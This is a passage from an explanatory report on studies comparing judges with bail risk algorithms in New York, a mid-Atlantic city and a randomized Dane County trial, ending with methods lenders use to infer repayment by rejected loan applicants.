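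The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The outcome is misconduct, which here means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm is a points system that uses facts such as age, earlier arrests and whether the defendant is on probation or parole. It scores the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest separately, but only the arrest score can trigger a recommendation to detain. It did so in 15.5% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released.

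Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing takes place by video and tends to last less than five minutes. The report includes facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or has a phone, and whether a pretrial officer thinks the defendant is a threat to someone. The researchers had copies of these reports, so they could examine much of what the judges knew beyond the algorithm's inputs.

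### Why the release rates must match

A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky, or because she accepts its ranking but wants to release more or fewer of them. In the second case, her overrides are not evidence of how well she predicts risk.

The algorithm recommends release for everyone with an arrest score of 18 or less, which is 84.5% of defendants. Suppose a judge follows its ranking exactly but releases everyone with a score up to 20, which is 92.1%. The researchers estimate that the misconduct rate would be 13.8% under the algorithm's cut-off and 14.2% under hers. She looks like the worse predictor, although her ranking is identical. If the algorithm also released 92.1%, its misconduct rate would be 14.2% too.

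The researchers therefore calculate, for each judge,

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

A positive number means the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. Her rate can be calculated from court records, but the algorithm's can't, because it would release some people she detained. Contraction doesn't fully show how an algorithm would do alone, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing risk from differences between judges.

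### Extending a line to full release

If a judge saw a random share of defendants and released all of them, her records would show the average risk among defendants, with no outcomes missing. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the results of such a "supremely lenient" judge by extrapolating from real judges, who release fewer people. The mid-Atlantic study also extrapolates across judges.

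Suppose three judges see similar defendants.

| Share released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants seen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 14% | 11.2 |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4 |
| 100% (estimated) | 18% | 18.0 |

The misconduct rate rises 2 points with each extra 10 points of leniency, so a straight line reaches 18% at full release. In the last column, moving from 80 releases to 90 adds 3.2 failures, so 32% of those ten people failed. Extending the line from 90 to 100 adds 3.6, so we have to assume that 36% of the ten people whom even the most lenient judge detained would have failed.

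That assumption may be wrong. The judges may all see that those ten people are dangerous. If 60% of them would fail, the true average is 20.4%, and an algorithm that released them would look safer than it is. If judges held them for reasons unrelated to risk and only 16% would fail, the true average is 16%. In both cases the true line bends after the last judge, where there are no data.

The estimate is less reliable when there are few lenient judges. Suppose no judge released more than 80% of defendants. A line through the first two judges still reaches 18% at 100% release, but there is no data for the last 20 points. If the second judge's failure rate had by chance been 14.5% instead of 14%, the line would reach 19.5%. The worst-case range also widens, from 14.4–24.4% to 11.2–31.2%.

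Many other studies of randomly assigned judges have to assume that the judges are equally good at predicting, but this method needs only the average relationship between leniency and misconduct. Differences in skill can still bias the estimate. Skill makes no difference at full release, because everyone is released. But if the more lenient judges also predict better, their low failure rates pull the line down, and it ends below the true average.

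### From the line to the algorithm's results

An algorithm that releases everyone with a score up to 18 has a misconduct rate equal to the average risk of all defendants with those scores, including those whom judges detained. To estimate that rate, the researchers excluded everyone with a higher score, then calculated each judge's release rate and the misconduct rate among those released. They fitted a line through the results for the 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They did this for nine cut-offs, five of which appear below, and joined the results to compare the algorithm with a judge at any release rate.

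| Algorithm releases scores up to | Share released | Estimated misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 17 | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 18 (actual cut-off) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 20 | 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 23 (everyone) | 100% | 14.7% |

The method is most reliable at the low cut-offs. Judges release most people with low scores, and generally at least one judge released all of them, so the line needs little or no extrapolation.

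The comparison also requires that judges see similar defendants. About 60 judges staffed the court in rotation, day and night. Within the same shift and period, defendants' recorded features were only weakly related to how lenient their judge was.

### How the judges did

At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers put the difference at about 300 offenses a year. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

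These shares include a correction for luck, since some judges heard only a little over 100 cases. Without it, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The correction assumes that true differences between judges follow a bell curve. A more flexible correction gave 92%, so the choice of correction matters little here.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other curves, outcomes and groups of defendants.

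| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curve that gives lenient judges more weight | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stays high throughout. In another check, the researchers followed the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then assumed first that all the remaining defendants would fail and then that none would. The share stayed between 87% and 90%. The same worst-case reasoning without the differences between judges gives a range from 0% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful. The result also doesn't depend on an especially sophisticated algorithm. Boosted trees like those in the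 New York study lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than these.

The published counts allow a rough check that involves no line. Judges released 3,142 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 29% of them committed misconduct. Judges also detained 3,784 people whom the algorithm would have released. If fewer than about 27% of this second group would have committed misconduct, the algorithm would have had a lower misconduct rate than the judges while releasing slightly more people. Among people whom the judges released and the algorithm would also have released, 14% committed misconduct. The second group was probably riskier than these people, since its members had an average of 13 earlier arrests, compared with 7. But they would have to be nearly twice as risky for the judges to have the lower misconduct rate.

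The size of the algorithm's advantage is less certain. The fitted line implies that only about 9% of those 3,784 people would have failed, which seems low for a group with longer records. If the true figure were 20%, the algorithm's advantage at its own cut-off would shrink from about 2 points to less than 1.

The comparison with random release is much weaker. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, whereas 15.9% of the people whom judges released did so. Taken literally, these figures mean that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. Both can be right only if just 9% or so of detained defendants would have committed misconduct had they been released. Yet two-fifths of them had scores high enough for the algorithm to recommend detention, and 29% of released defendants with such scores committed misconduct.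 The 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. When only missed court dates or only felony charges are counted, most judges did better than random release.

Judges might have had other aims, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. Under the law in this city, they should consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. A judge could still have aims that these groups don't capture, such as sparing parents jail.

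All of these judges had seen the algorithm's advice, and it influenced them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The mid-Atlantic results therefore compare judges who have an algorithm's help with the algorithm alone, and can't show how the judges would do without it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct, though the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests otherwise.

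### What separates the better judges

To study differences in skill, the researchers put 43 judges in a low-skill group because each was at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the algorithm. They put the other 19 in a high-skill group. This group is three times as large as the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm, so it must include some who probably don't.

Some of the difference between the groups is luck, because the researchers sorted judges by their results. But a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise, so her record seems to reflect something lasting.

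The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Two judges who each agreed with the algorithm in 82% of cases would get the same agreement score, even if one judge's overrides prevented misconduct and the other's added to it.

The researchers also used recorded features to build a model of each group's release decisions, much like the predicted judge in New York. They compared the judges with these models and with the original algorithm at the same release rates.

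| Difference in misconduct, in percentage points | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Model of their decisions, compared with the algorithm | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Actual decisions, compared with the model | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Actual decisions, compared with the algorithm | −1.5 | +3.5 |

In New York, unrecorded influences on judges' decisions did more harm than good overall. In this setting, they made low-skill judges' decisions worse but improved those of high-skill judges. A court that replaced every judge with a model of her own decisions would therefore get better decisions than the low-skill judges make, but worse ones than the high-skill judges make.

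This test is not fully independent. The researchers had already sorted the judges by results, and the two models perform almost equally well, so the high-skill group was almost certain to beat its model. The similarity between the models is more informative, because it means the difference between the groups doesn't come from how they use the recorded features.

Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in private information, and the written reports partly support this. Among defendants with the same score and record, those with an out-of-state address were 9 percentage points less likely to be released under low-skill judges but only 3 points less likely under high-skill ones. An out-of-state address wasn't a strong predictor of misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the high-skill ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, substance abuse and the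 defendant's finances when deciding whether to require money bail.

Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to alarming cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill ones. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. The drop was concentrated among nonwhite defendants, and misconduct among the people released did not detectably fall. The difference between the two groups of judges is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

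The conditions that high-skill judges set for release may also explain their better results. These judges required pretrial supervision 12.8 points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9.3 points more often, and they set money bail 9.9 points less often. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, they would have better results even if they chose the same people to release. The researchers point out that choosing the right conditions also takes private information. But if the conditions do prevent misconduct, a court could get some of the benefit by attaching them to the algorithm's releases, without asking judges to overrule it.

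High-skill judges would be hard to pick out in advance. Experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor didn't predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with so many traits tested, one such result could be chance. High-skill judges tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and nonwhite defendants with the same misconduct potential, so their accuracy doesn't seem to have made them less fair.

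### Training a model on the corrected data

Extrapolating across judges can also correct a model trained only on released defendants. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) estimated what a model would learn about misconduct, again defined as a missed court date or a new arrest, if every defendant had been released. They used 567,687 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 265 judges.

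Their model is a linear regression with 12 features, such as age, type of charge and earlier felony convictions, but not race. Fitting one normally requires an outcome for every person, but the weights depend only on certain averages. Most of these don't involve misconduct and can be calculated for everyone from the files. The others include the share of all defendants who have a felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. The researchers calculated that share among each judge's released defendants and extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone is released. They did the same for every feature, which let them calculate the weights without knowing what any particular detained person would have done.

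They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for misconduct, 0 for none). They measured racial disparity by comparing the average risk scores of Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

| Model | Extra predicted risk for Black defendants | Error compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on released defendants | 2.5 points | – |
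| Corrected for missing outcomes | 2.7 points | about 12.5% lower |
| Corrected, with adjusted features | 0 | 12.1% lower |

Correcting for the missing outcomes improved accuracy but left the disparity almost unchanged, because the disparity comes from the features. Suppose that Black defendants are 8 points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of biased policing, and that the model adds 10 points of risk for a conviction. That feature then adds 0.08 × 10, or 0.8 points, to the average gap. In general,

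gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ₁₂β₁₂

where Γ is the racial difference in a feature among people with the same misconduct potential and β is the model's weight on it. To remove the gap, the researchers subtracted Γ from each feature for Black defendants and fitted the model again. Every term in the sum is then zero, whatever the weights. The ordinary model had left race out and still produced a gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had found the same for both a sophisticated machine learning model and a simpler regression.

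The gain in accuracy needs some caution because the researchers calculated the error from the same extrapolated averages that they used to set the weights. Under those averages, the corrected model has the lowest error possible for a linear model with these features, so it was certain to do at least as well as the ordinary one. Only the size of the gain is informative, and it depends on the extrapolation. Some New York judges released 85% or more of defendants, but none released everyone, so the researchers had to extend the trend beyond the data. The gap in the corrected model was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic curve.

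Removing the disparity depends much less on that stretch. When the researchers adjusted the features using only released defendants, the estimated gap among all defendants was between 0.2 and 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A court without randomly assigned judges could therefore probably remove most of the gap, even though it could not make the correction for missing outcomes.

The adjustment doesn't remove bias in the outcome itself. A new arrest is only a proxy for misconduct, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could affect this measure. If police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same behavior, the adjusted model still counts the extra arrests as extra risk. The adjusted model may also be unlawful because it uses race to calculate the scores, although a model that gives Black defendants higher scores than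 white defendants with the same misconduct potential may itself be unlawful because of its effects.

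## A randomized trial of risk scores in Dane County, Wisconsin

Unlike the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, which used records from ordinary court cases, Dane County, home to Madison, ran an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official who set bail received a risk score in half of the cases and decided the other half without it. The score moved some decisions toward its recommendations, but researchers found no sign that it made the decisions more accurate. They also found that following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the official's decisions did.

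### How the trial worked

The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system designed for use anywhere in the United States. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags defendants with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework (DMF), combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a type of bail.

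Defendants still in custody after their arrest go before a court commissioner, who has two main options. A signature bond lets the defendant leave without paying anything. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, and someone who can't pay may stay in jail until the case ends. Each hearing lasts three to seven minutes.

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed the trial with the county. As Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the commissioner received a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases, so the trial mostly compares one person's decisions with and without the printout.

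### How randomization cancels the missing outcomes

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They count two kinds of error. A miss is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. Needless cash bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again after a signature bond. Court records show every miss, but selective labels hide the second kind of error. The court can see what people do after they pay cash bail and go home, but they might have behaved differently with no money at stake.

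Let D = 1 stand for cash bail and D = 0 for a signature bond. Let Y(0) = 1 if the defendant would be arrested again after a signature bond, and Y(0) = 0 if not. The share of decisions that are errors is then

error rate = P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1) + P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0)

The first term is the misses. The second is the needless cash bail, which nobody can count directly. But everyone who would have stayed out of trouble received either a signature bond or cash bail, so

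P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0)

For people with a signature bond, Y(0) is simply the recorded outcome Y. Substituting gives

error rate = P(Y(0) = 0) + P(D = 0, Y = 1) − P(D = 0, Y = 0)

Court records supply the last two terms. The first, the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond, is unknown. It depends on the defendants, not on the commissioner's decisions, so random assignment makes it the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when an analyst subtracts one error rate from the other.

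Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 600 | 600 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

If 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble, the commissioner imposed needless cash bail on 100 people in each half, and the total errors are 250 without the score and 240 with it. If 800 would, the totals are 350 and 340. Nobody knows which pair is right, but the score prevents ten errors either way. The number who would stay out of trouble also cancels out of the comparison if one kind of error counts for more than the other.

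This method requires neither a lenient judge nor extrapolation beyond the data. It also works however much private information the commissioner has, because the derivation does not depend on how he chose.

The comparison assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not have held in the trial, because both lawyers received the printout and the commissioner usually referred to it aloud in court. The county's pretrial office also used the printout to decide how closely to supervise people after release, and used its own judgment for defendants without one. If closer supervision prevents arrests, the share of people who would stay out of trouble could differ between the two halves of the trial, and then that share wouldn't cancel exactly.

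Hanson also told the researchers that he had become better at guessing what the PSA would show in cases without a printout. To the extent that he guessed correctly, the trial understates the effect of having the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced a related problem, the influence of one case on another, by studying only first arrests.

### Closer agreement, but no clear gain in accuracy

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, gives the number of cases in which the commissioner's decision matched the PSA's recommendation. For defendants without a printout, the researchers used the recommendation he would have seen.

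| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Only the commissioner chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The commissioner would have made the choice the PSA recommended in 70% of cases without seeing it. Seeing the printout raised that by 5.6 percentage points, to about three in four, so the second column alone could make him seem to rely on the PSA more than he did. He gave signature bonds to 705 people in each half, or about 75%, so the printout affected who received cash bail more than how many people did.

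Agreement rose, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the error rate, misses, or needless cash bail. This held for men and women and for white and nonwhite defendants. The 2024 version reports the same result for missed court dates and violent arrests. The researchers also found no significant evidence that the commissioner was choosing correctly which recommendations to override.

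They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the interim sample may still be too small to reveal a modest improvement. With about 945 defendants in each half, the difference between the two error rates has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points before any adjustment for defendants' recorded features. The printout raised agreement by less than 6 points, so any gain in accuracy was probably smaller than that margin.

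Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that in the full trial 28% of defendants were arrested again when the printout was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The printout also had no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

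The printout did change decisions. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the second-highest, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he didn't. Most of that difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why these changes made no difference. The first is that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Defendants scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. The second is that cash bail did little. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if given a signature bond but not if given cash bail, so even a tool that identified all of them could lower the misconduct rate by only about 5 percentage points.

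If the second explanation is right, the final results can't show whether the commissioner's decisions became more accurate. A commissioner could get much better at identifying people who will be arrested again, and the number of arrests would hardly change, because giving those people cash bail wouldn't prevent the arrests. The accuracy comparison still depends on the interim data.

The printout may have made decisions more consistent. In the first year of data, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied considerably less when the commissioner had the printout. In New York, a model that copied the judges did better than they did, apparently because it was more consistent. The Dane County results suggest that consistency is less useful when the tool ranks people poorly or the decision has little effect.

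Hanson was sure that the score helped. In December 2019 a researcher asked him what he would say if it had no effect on arrests, court attendance or time in jail, and he said he would be "astonished". The county was confident enough to announce, before the lab had published any results, that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

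### What the score would do alone

The PSA never set bail by itself, so there is no third group of defendants to compare with the other two. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate what it would have recommended in every case. Only the cases where its recommendation differed from the commissioner's decision affect the comparison.

In the half of the trial without the printout, the commissioner gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail. The court recorded whether those people were arrested again. In another 89 cases, the commissioner imposed cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows whether those people would have been arrested again after a signature bond, so the analyst can only consider the two extremes, that all of them would have been or that none would.

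Suppose 49 of the 195 were arrested again, which matches the 25% rate in the full data. Letting the PSA decide would then change the number of errors as follows.

| | If none of the 89 would be arrested again | If all of the 89 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 49 fewer | 40 more |
| Needless cash bail | 57 more | 146 more |
| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

The PSA imposes more needless cash bail in both columns. It could have imposed less only if more than 106 of the 195 people, or 54%, had been arrested again. It could have had either more or fewer misses.

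Including data from the half with the printout narrows the range for all errors from about 19 percentage points to at most 15. The commissioner imposed cash bail against the PSA's advice in 7.4% of cases in that half, compared with 9.4% in the other half, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because the two halves contain similar people, the outcomes observed in one limit the possible outcomes in the other.

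The published results follow the same pattern. Following the PSA alone would lead to significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner's decisions, whether or not the commissioner saw the printout, while the difference in misses is generally not significant. The PSA is significantly worse in total errors among nonwhite defendants, but the overall comparison depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a miss, the commissioner does better. At lower weights, the data don't show which is better. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

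The 2024 version gives a similar threshold of 1.63 for missed court dates, which are more relevant to the commissioner's decision because, under Wisconsin law, bail should be only as high as needed to bring the defendant back to court. The threshold falls to 0.35 for violent arrests. But only 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so by that measure nearly all cash bail counts as needless, and whoever imposes less of it will look better.

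These results concern the final recommendation, which reflects local policy as well as risk. Hanson paid most attention to the score for missing court and little to the recommendation, because he doubted that the framework behind it was based on evidence. He may have been right to separate the two, since a reasonable ranking of risk can still lead to a poor recommendation if the cut-off is badly chosen.

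Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of cases in which the PSA would help, using simple rules based on its three ratings. For new arrests, the best rule of the kind they highlight would show the printout only when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on. It would lower the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the printout. A rule for when the commissioner should obey the PSA covers similar cases and guarantees an improvement of 0.4 points. Both gains are small, and the researchers measured them on the same data they used to choose the rules.

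### A language model sets bail

The same method can assess any decision-maker that gives a recommendation for every case, including one that didn't exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in April 2024. They asked the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it 12 facts about each defendant that the PSA also uses, and had it choose between release and cash bail.

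Llama 3 recommended needless cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner imposed it, overall and in every group the researchers examined. As with the PSA, the difference in misses was generally not significant. The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues also reports a higher overall error rate for Llama 3.

The researchers told Llama 3 to impose cash bail if the risks of misconduct were too high, and to release the person if the risk of unnecessary jail was too high, but they didn't define "too high". Llama 3 had never seen Dane County's outcomes, so it had to guess the threshold, and its guess was too strict. The researchers also asked for the decision before the explanation. Language models write their text in order, so any reasoning in the explanation came too late to affect the decision.

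The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes one early model's answers to one prompt. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and many now reason through a problem before they answer. The researchers have published their data, so others can repeat the comparison with a newer model. A better model might find patterns that the PSA's simple point system misses, but it would still have only a dozen facts about each person. A fairer test would also include the court's rate of cash bail in the prompt, or use the model only to estimate risk and set the cut-off separately.

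### Why other studies favor algorithms

In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model could choose whom to release better than judges did, and Angelova and colleagues estimated that an algorithm beat 90% of judges in a mid-Atlantic city. *Man and Machine*, the 2026 review of AI advice to judges, separates three questions about such tools: how well they predict, whether they predict better than judges, and whether judges decide better with them. A tool can do well on any of these and badly on the next. For example, it could predict better than most judges but have no effect on their decisions if they ignore its advice.

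Differences in release rates probably explain much of the conflict over whether algorithms beat judges. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies compared judges and algorithms that released equal shares of defendants. But in Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the commissioner imposed it on 25%. If 25% of defendants would be arrested again, even a perfect predictor that imposed cash bail on 36% would do so needlessly in 11% of cases. A judge who imposed it on 20% and was wrong half the time would do so needlessly in 10%, despite being much worse at prediction.

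The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against adopting the PSA's current recommendations, but weak evidence about how well the PSA ranks people. A version with a higher cut-off, recommending cash bail for 25% of people, would better test the ranking, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could provide bounds for that version.

The weight on needless detention also affects the comparison unless the judge and the algorithm detain the same number of people. Dane County's commissioner does clearly better than the algorithm only if one considers needless cash bail much worse than a miss, at least when the outcome is a new arrest or a missed court date.

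The algorithms also differ. The New York researchers trained their model on the city's own cases, whereas the PSA uses the same points everywhere. According to *Man and Machine*, its designers appear to have rounded the weights from a logistic regression to whole numbers. But simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-Atlantic algorithm is also a points system. The New York model's AUROC of 0.707 is also within the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that an earlier review found for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different places and outcomes. The 2026 review finds mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and suggests it has little advantage when the inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal history.

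The trial also involved few judges. Hanson may be one of the minority who do better than an algorithm. He may also have had better information than the mid-Atlantic judges, who usually decided from a written report. In Dane County, a prosecutor and a public defender both spoke in person, and the defender could raise the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, none of which the PSA uses. A trial dominated by one commissioner can't show whether his skill, his information or the tool's weakness made the difference.

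The studies conflict less on whether judges decide better with an algorithm. The largest gains in New York come from simulations in which judges always follow the model. In the Dane County trial, a real commissioner could ignore the advice, and it changed few of his decisions. *Man and Machine* finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions across the research it covers. It also finds that overrides are frequent and that there is little evidence about when they help.

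That review is not systematic, covers mainly older tools, and draws most of its evidence from the United States. It identified only one criminal justice agency using modern machine learning to assess risk, the Pennsylvania parole board. The modest effects so far may therefore be a poor guide to how judges would respond to a much more accurate system. Trials with more judges would help, and as of January 2024 the Danser team's lab was running randomized studies of the PSA in other places.

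## Consumer loans and the repayment of rejected applicants

A lender can approve a few loans at random to see who repays, an experiment that a court can hardly run when deciding which defendants to release. Two lenders have done something close to this and shared their records with researchers. Researchers have used the records to test the usual methods of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, and the results are mostly discouraging.

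Lenders rate applicants with a scorecard, a model that estimates the chance of default. They build each new scorecard from the repayments of people whom an earlier scorecard or a loan officer approved, so it is based on little data about the kinds of people they usually reject. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, give the extreme example of a lender that rejects everyone who is unemployed and so can't learn from its records how much unemployment affects the chance of default.

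Lenders also tend to test a scorecard on past borrowers, which makes it look better than it is. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that approved 15% of applicants in a population where 70% would default. Among the 20–40% of people the scorecard rated safest, the default rate was about 1% when it was tested on past borrowers and 21% when it was tested on applicants in general. The first test is far easier because the safest 30% of past borrowers are less than 5% of all applicants.

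### Rejection by a score and rejection by a person

Let a(x) be the share of applicants with recorded features x whom the lender approves. Their overall risk is

P(default | x) = a(x) · P(default | x, approved) + (1 − a(x)) · P(default | x, rejected)

The lender knows what share of applicants it approved and what share of those defaulted, but not what share of rejected applicants would have defaulted. Suppose it approves 80 of 100 similar applicants and 10% of those 80 default. If the other 20 would have defaulted at the same rate, the overall risk is 10%. If a loan officer rejected those 20 for a good reason and 40% of them would have defaulted, the overall risk is 16%.

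When a lender follows a recorded score without exception, private information does not affect the decision, and selection on observables holds. But the lender then treats everyone with the same features alike, so a(x) is either 0 or 1. Because no one below the cut-off gets a loan, the analyst has to assume that the repayment pattern above the cut-off continues below it.

Overrides cause a different problem. A British loan officer may find a county court judgment, a public record of unpaid debt, that isn't in the model's data, and reject an applicant who passed the score. Approved applicants are then safer than rejected ones with the same recorded features, so a model trained on the approved applicants will underestimate risk. The same can happen without a loan officer if a new privacy law stops a lender from using a fact that its old scorecard relied on. That fact influenced who got a loan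 but is missing from the new model's data.

It is hard to tell from the data which kind of rejection occurred, because the facts that would settle it are missing. Good records help, since a lender that has kept every old scorecard and logged every override will know whether anything else affected its decisions.

### How lenders guess the missing repayments

Reject inference covers several quite different methods. A lender might have 200 applicants with a predicted default risk of 20%, approve 100 of them and reject the other 100.

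The simplest method is extrapolation. The analyst fits a model to the approved applicants, uses it to label the rejected ones, and trains a new model on both groups. A common version labels an applicant as a defaulter only if the predicted risk is above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, all 100 rejected applicants are labelled as good, although the model predicts that about 20 would default. Even with better labels, this method adds no new information about repayment. It assumes selection on observables, and it fails if the relationship between applicants' characteristics and repayment changes below the approval cut-off.

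Reweighting gives each approved applicant a weight of 1 / a(x), so that approved applicants of a type the lender usually rejects count for more. In the example, each borrower counts twice. But if the lender approved only one in 50 applicants of some type, each of those borrowers counts 50 times, and a single lucky repayment can distort the model. Reweighting also assumes selection on observables, and it can't help with types of applicants the lender never approved.

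Parcelling allows for private information. The analyst assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score. If 20% of approved applicants with a given score defaulted, the analyst might assume a 30% default rate for rejected applicants with that score and randomly label 30 of every 100 as defaults. This works if the analyst chooses the right increase, but the analyst can't determine it from the lender's own data.

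Self-labelling adds rejected applicants to the training data in stages. A model scores the applicants and labels only those with the most extreme scores, the analyst retrains it with those labels, and the process repeats. The method relies on extreme scores being accurate. These scores may be badly wrong for people unlike any past borrower, and each later round then trains the model on those errors.

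Heckman-type models apply Heckman's correction for private information to loan approvals, so they suit lenders whose staff often override the score. They usually keep his bell-curve assumption, and they work best when the repayment model leaves out something that affected approval. They have nothing to correct if the lender followed its score exactly, because then nothing unrecorded influenced approval.

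### A Spanish lender's random approvals

Researchers can rarely tell which method works best, because that requires knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Of the applications it scored, Monedo approved 39,579 and rejected 18,047. It approved another 1,967 without scoring them, to create a sample that represented everyone who applied. The data include 2,409 features per application, from bank transactions to the number of clicks on the online form.

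A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among applicants who passed the score, 39% of loans went bad, compared with 66% in the random sample.

Monedo had approved 20–40% of applicants. If it approved 30%, those two rates imply that about 78% of the people it rejected would have had bad loans. The old scorecard was therefore useful, though roughly one in five of those it rejected would have repaid. The study's files contain more approvals than rejections, so they must leave out many rejected applicants.

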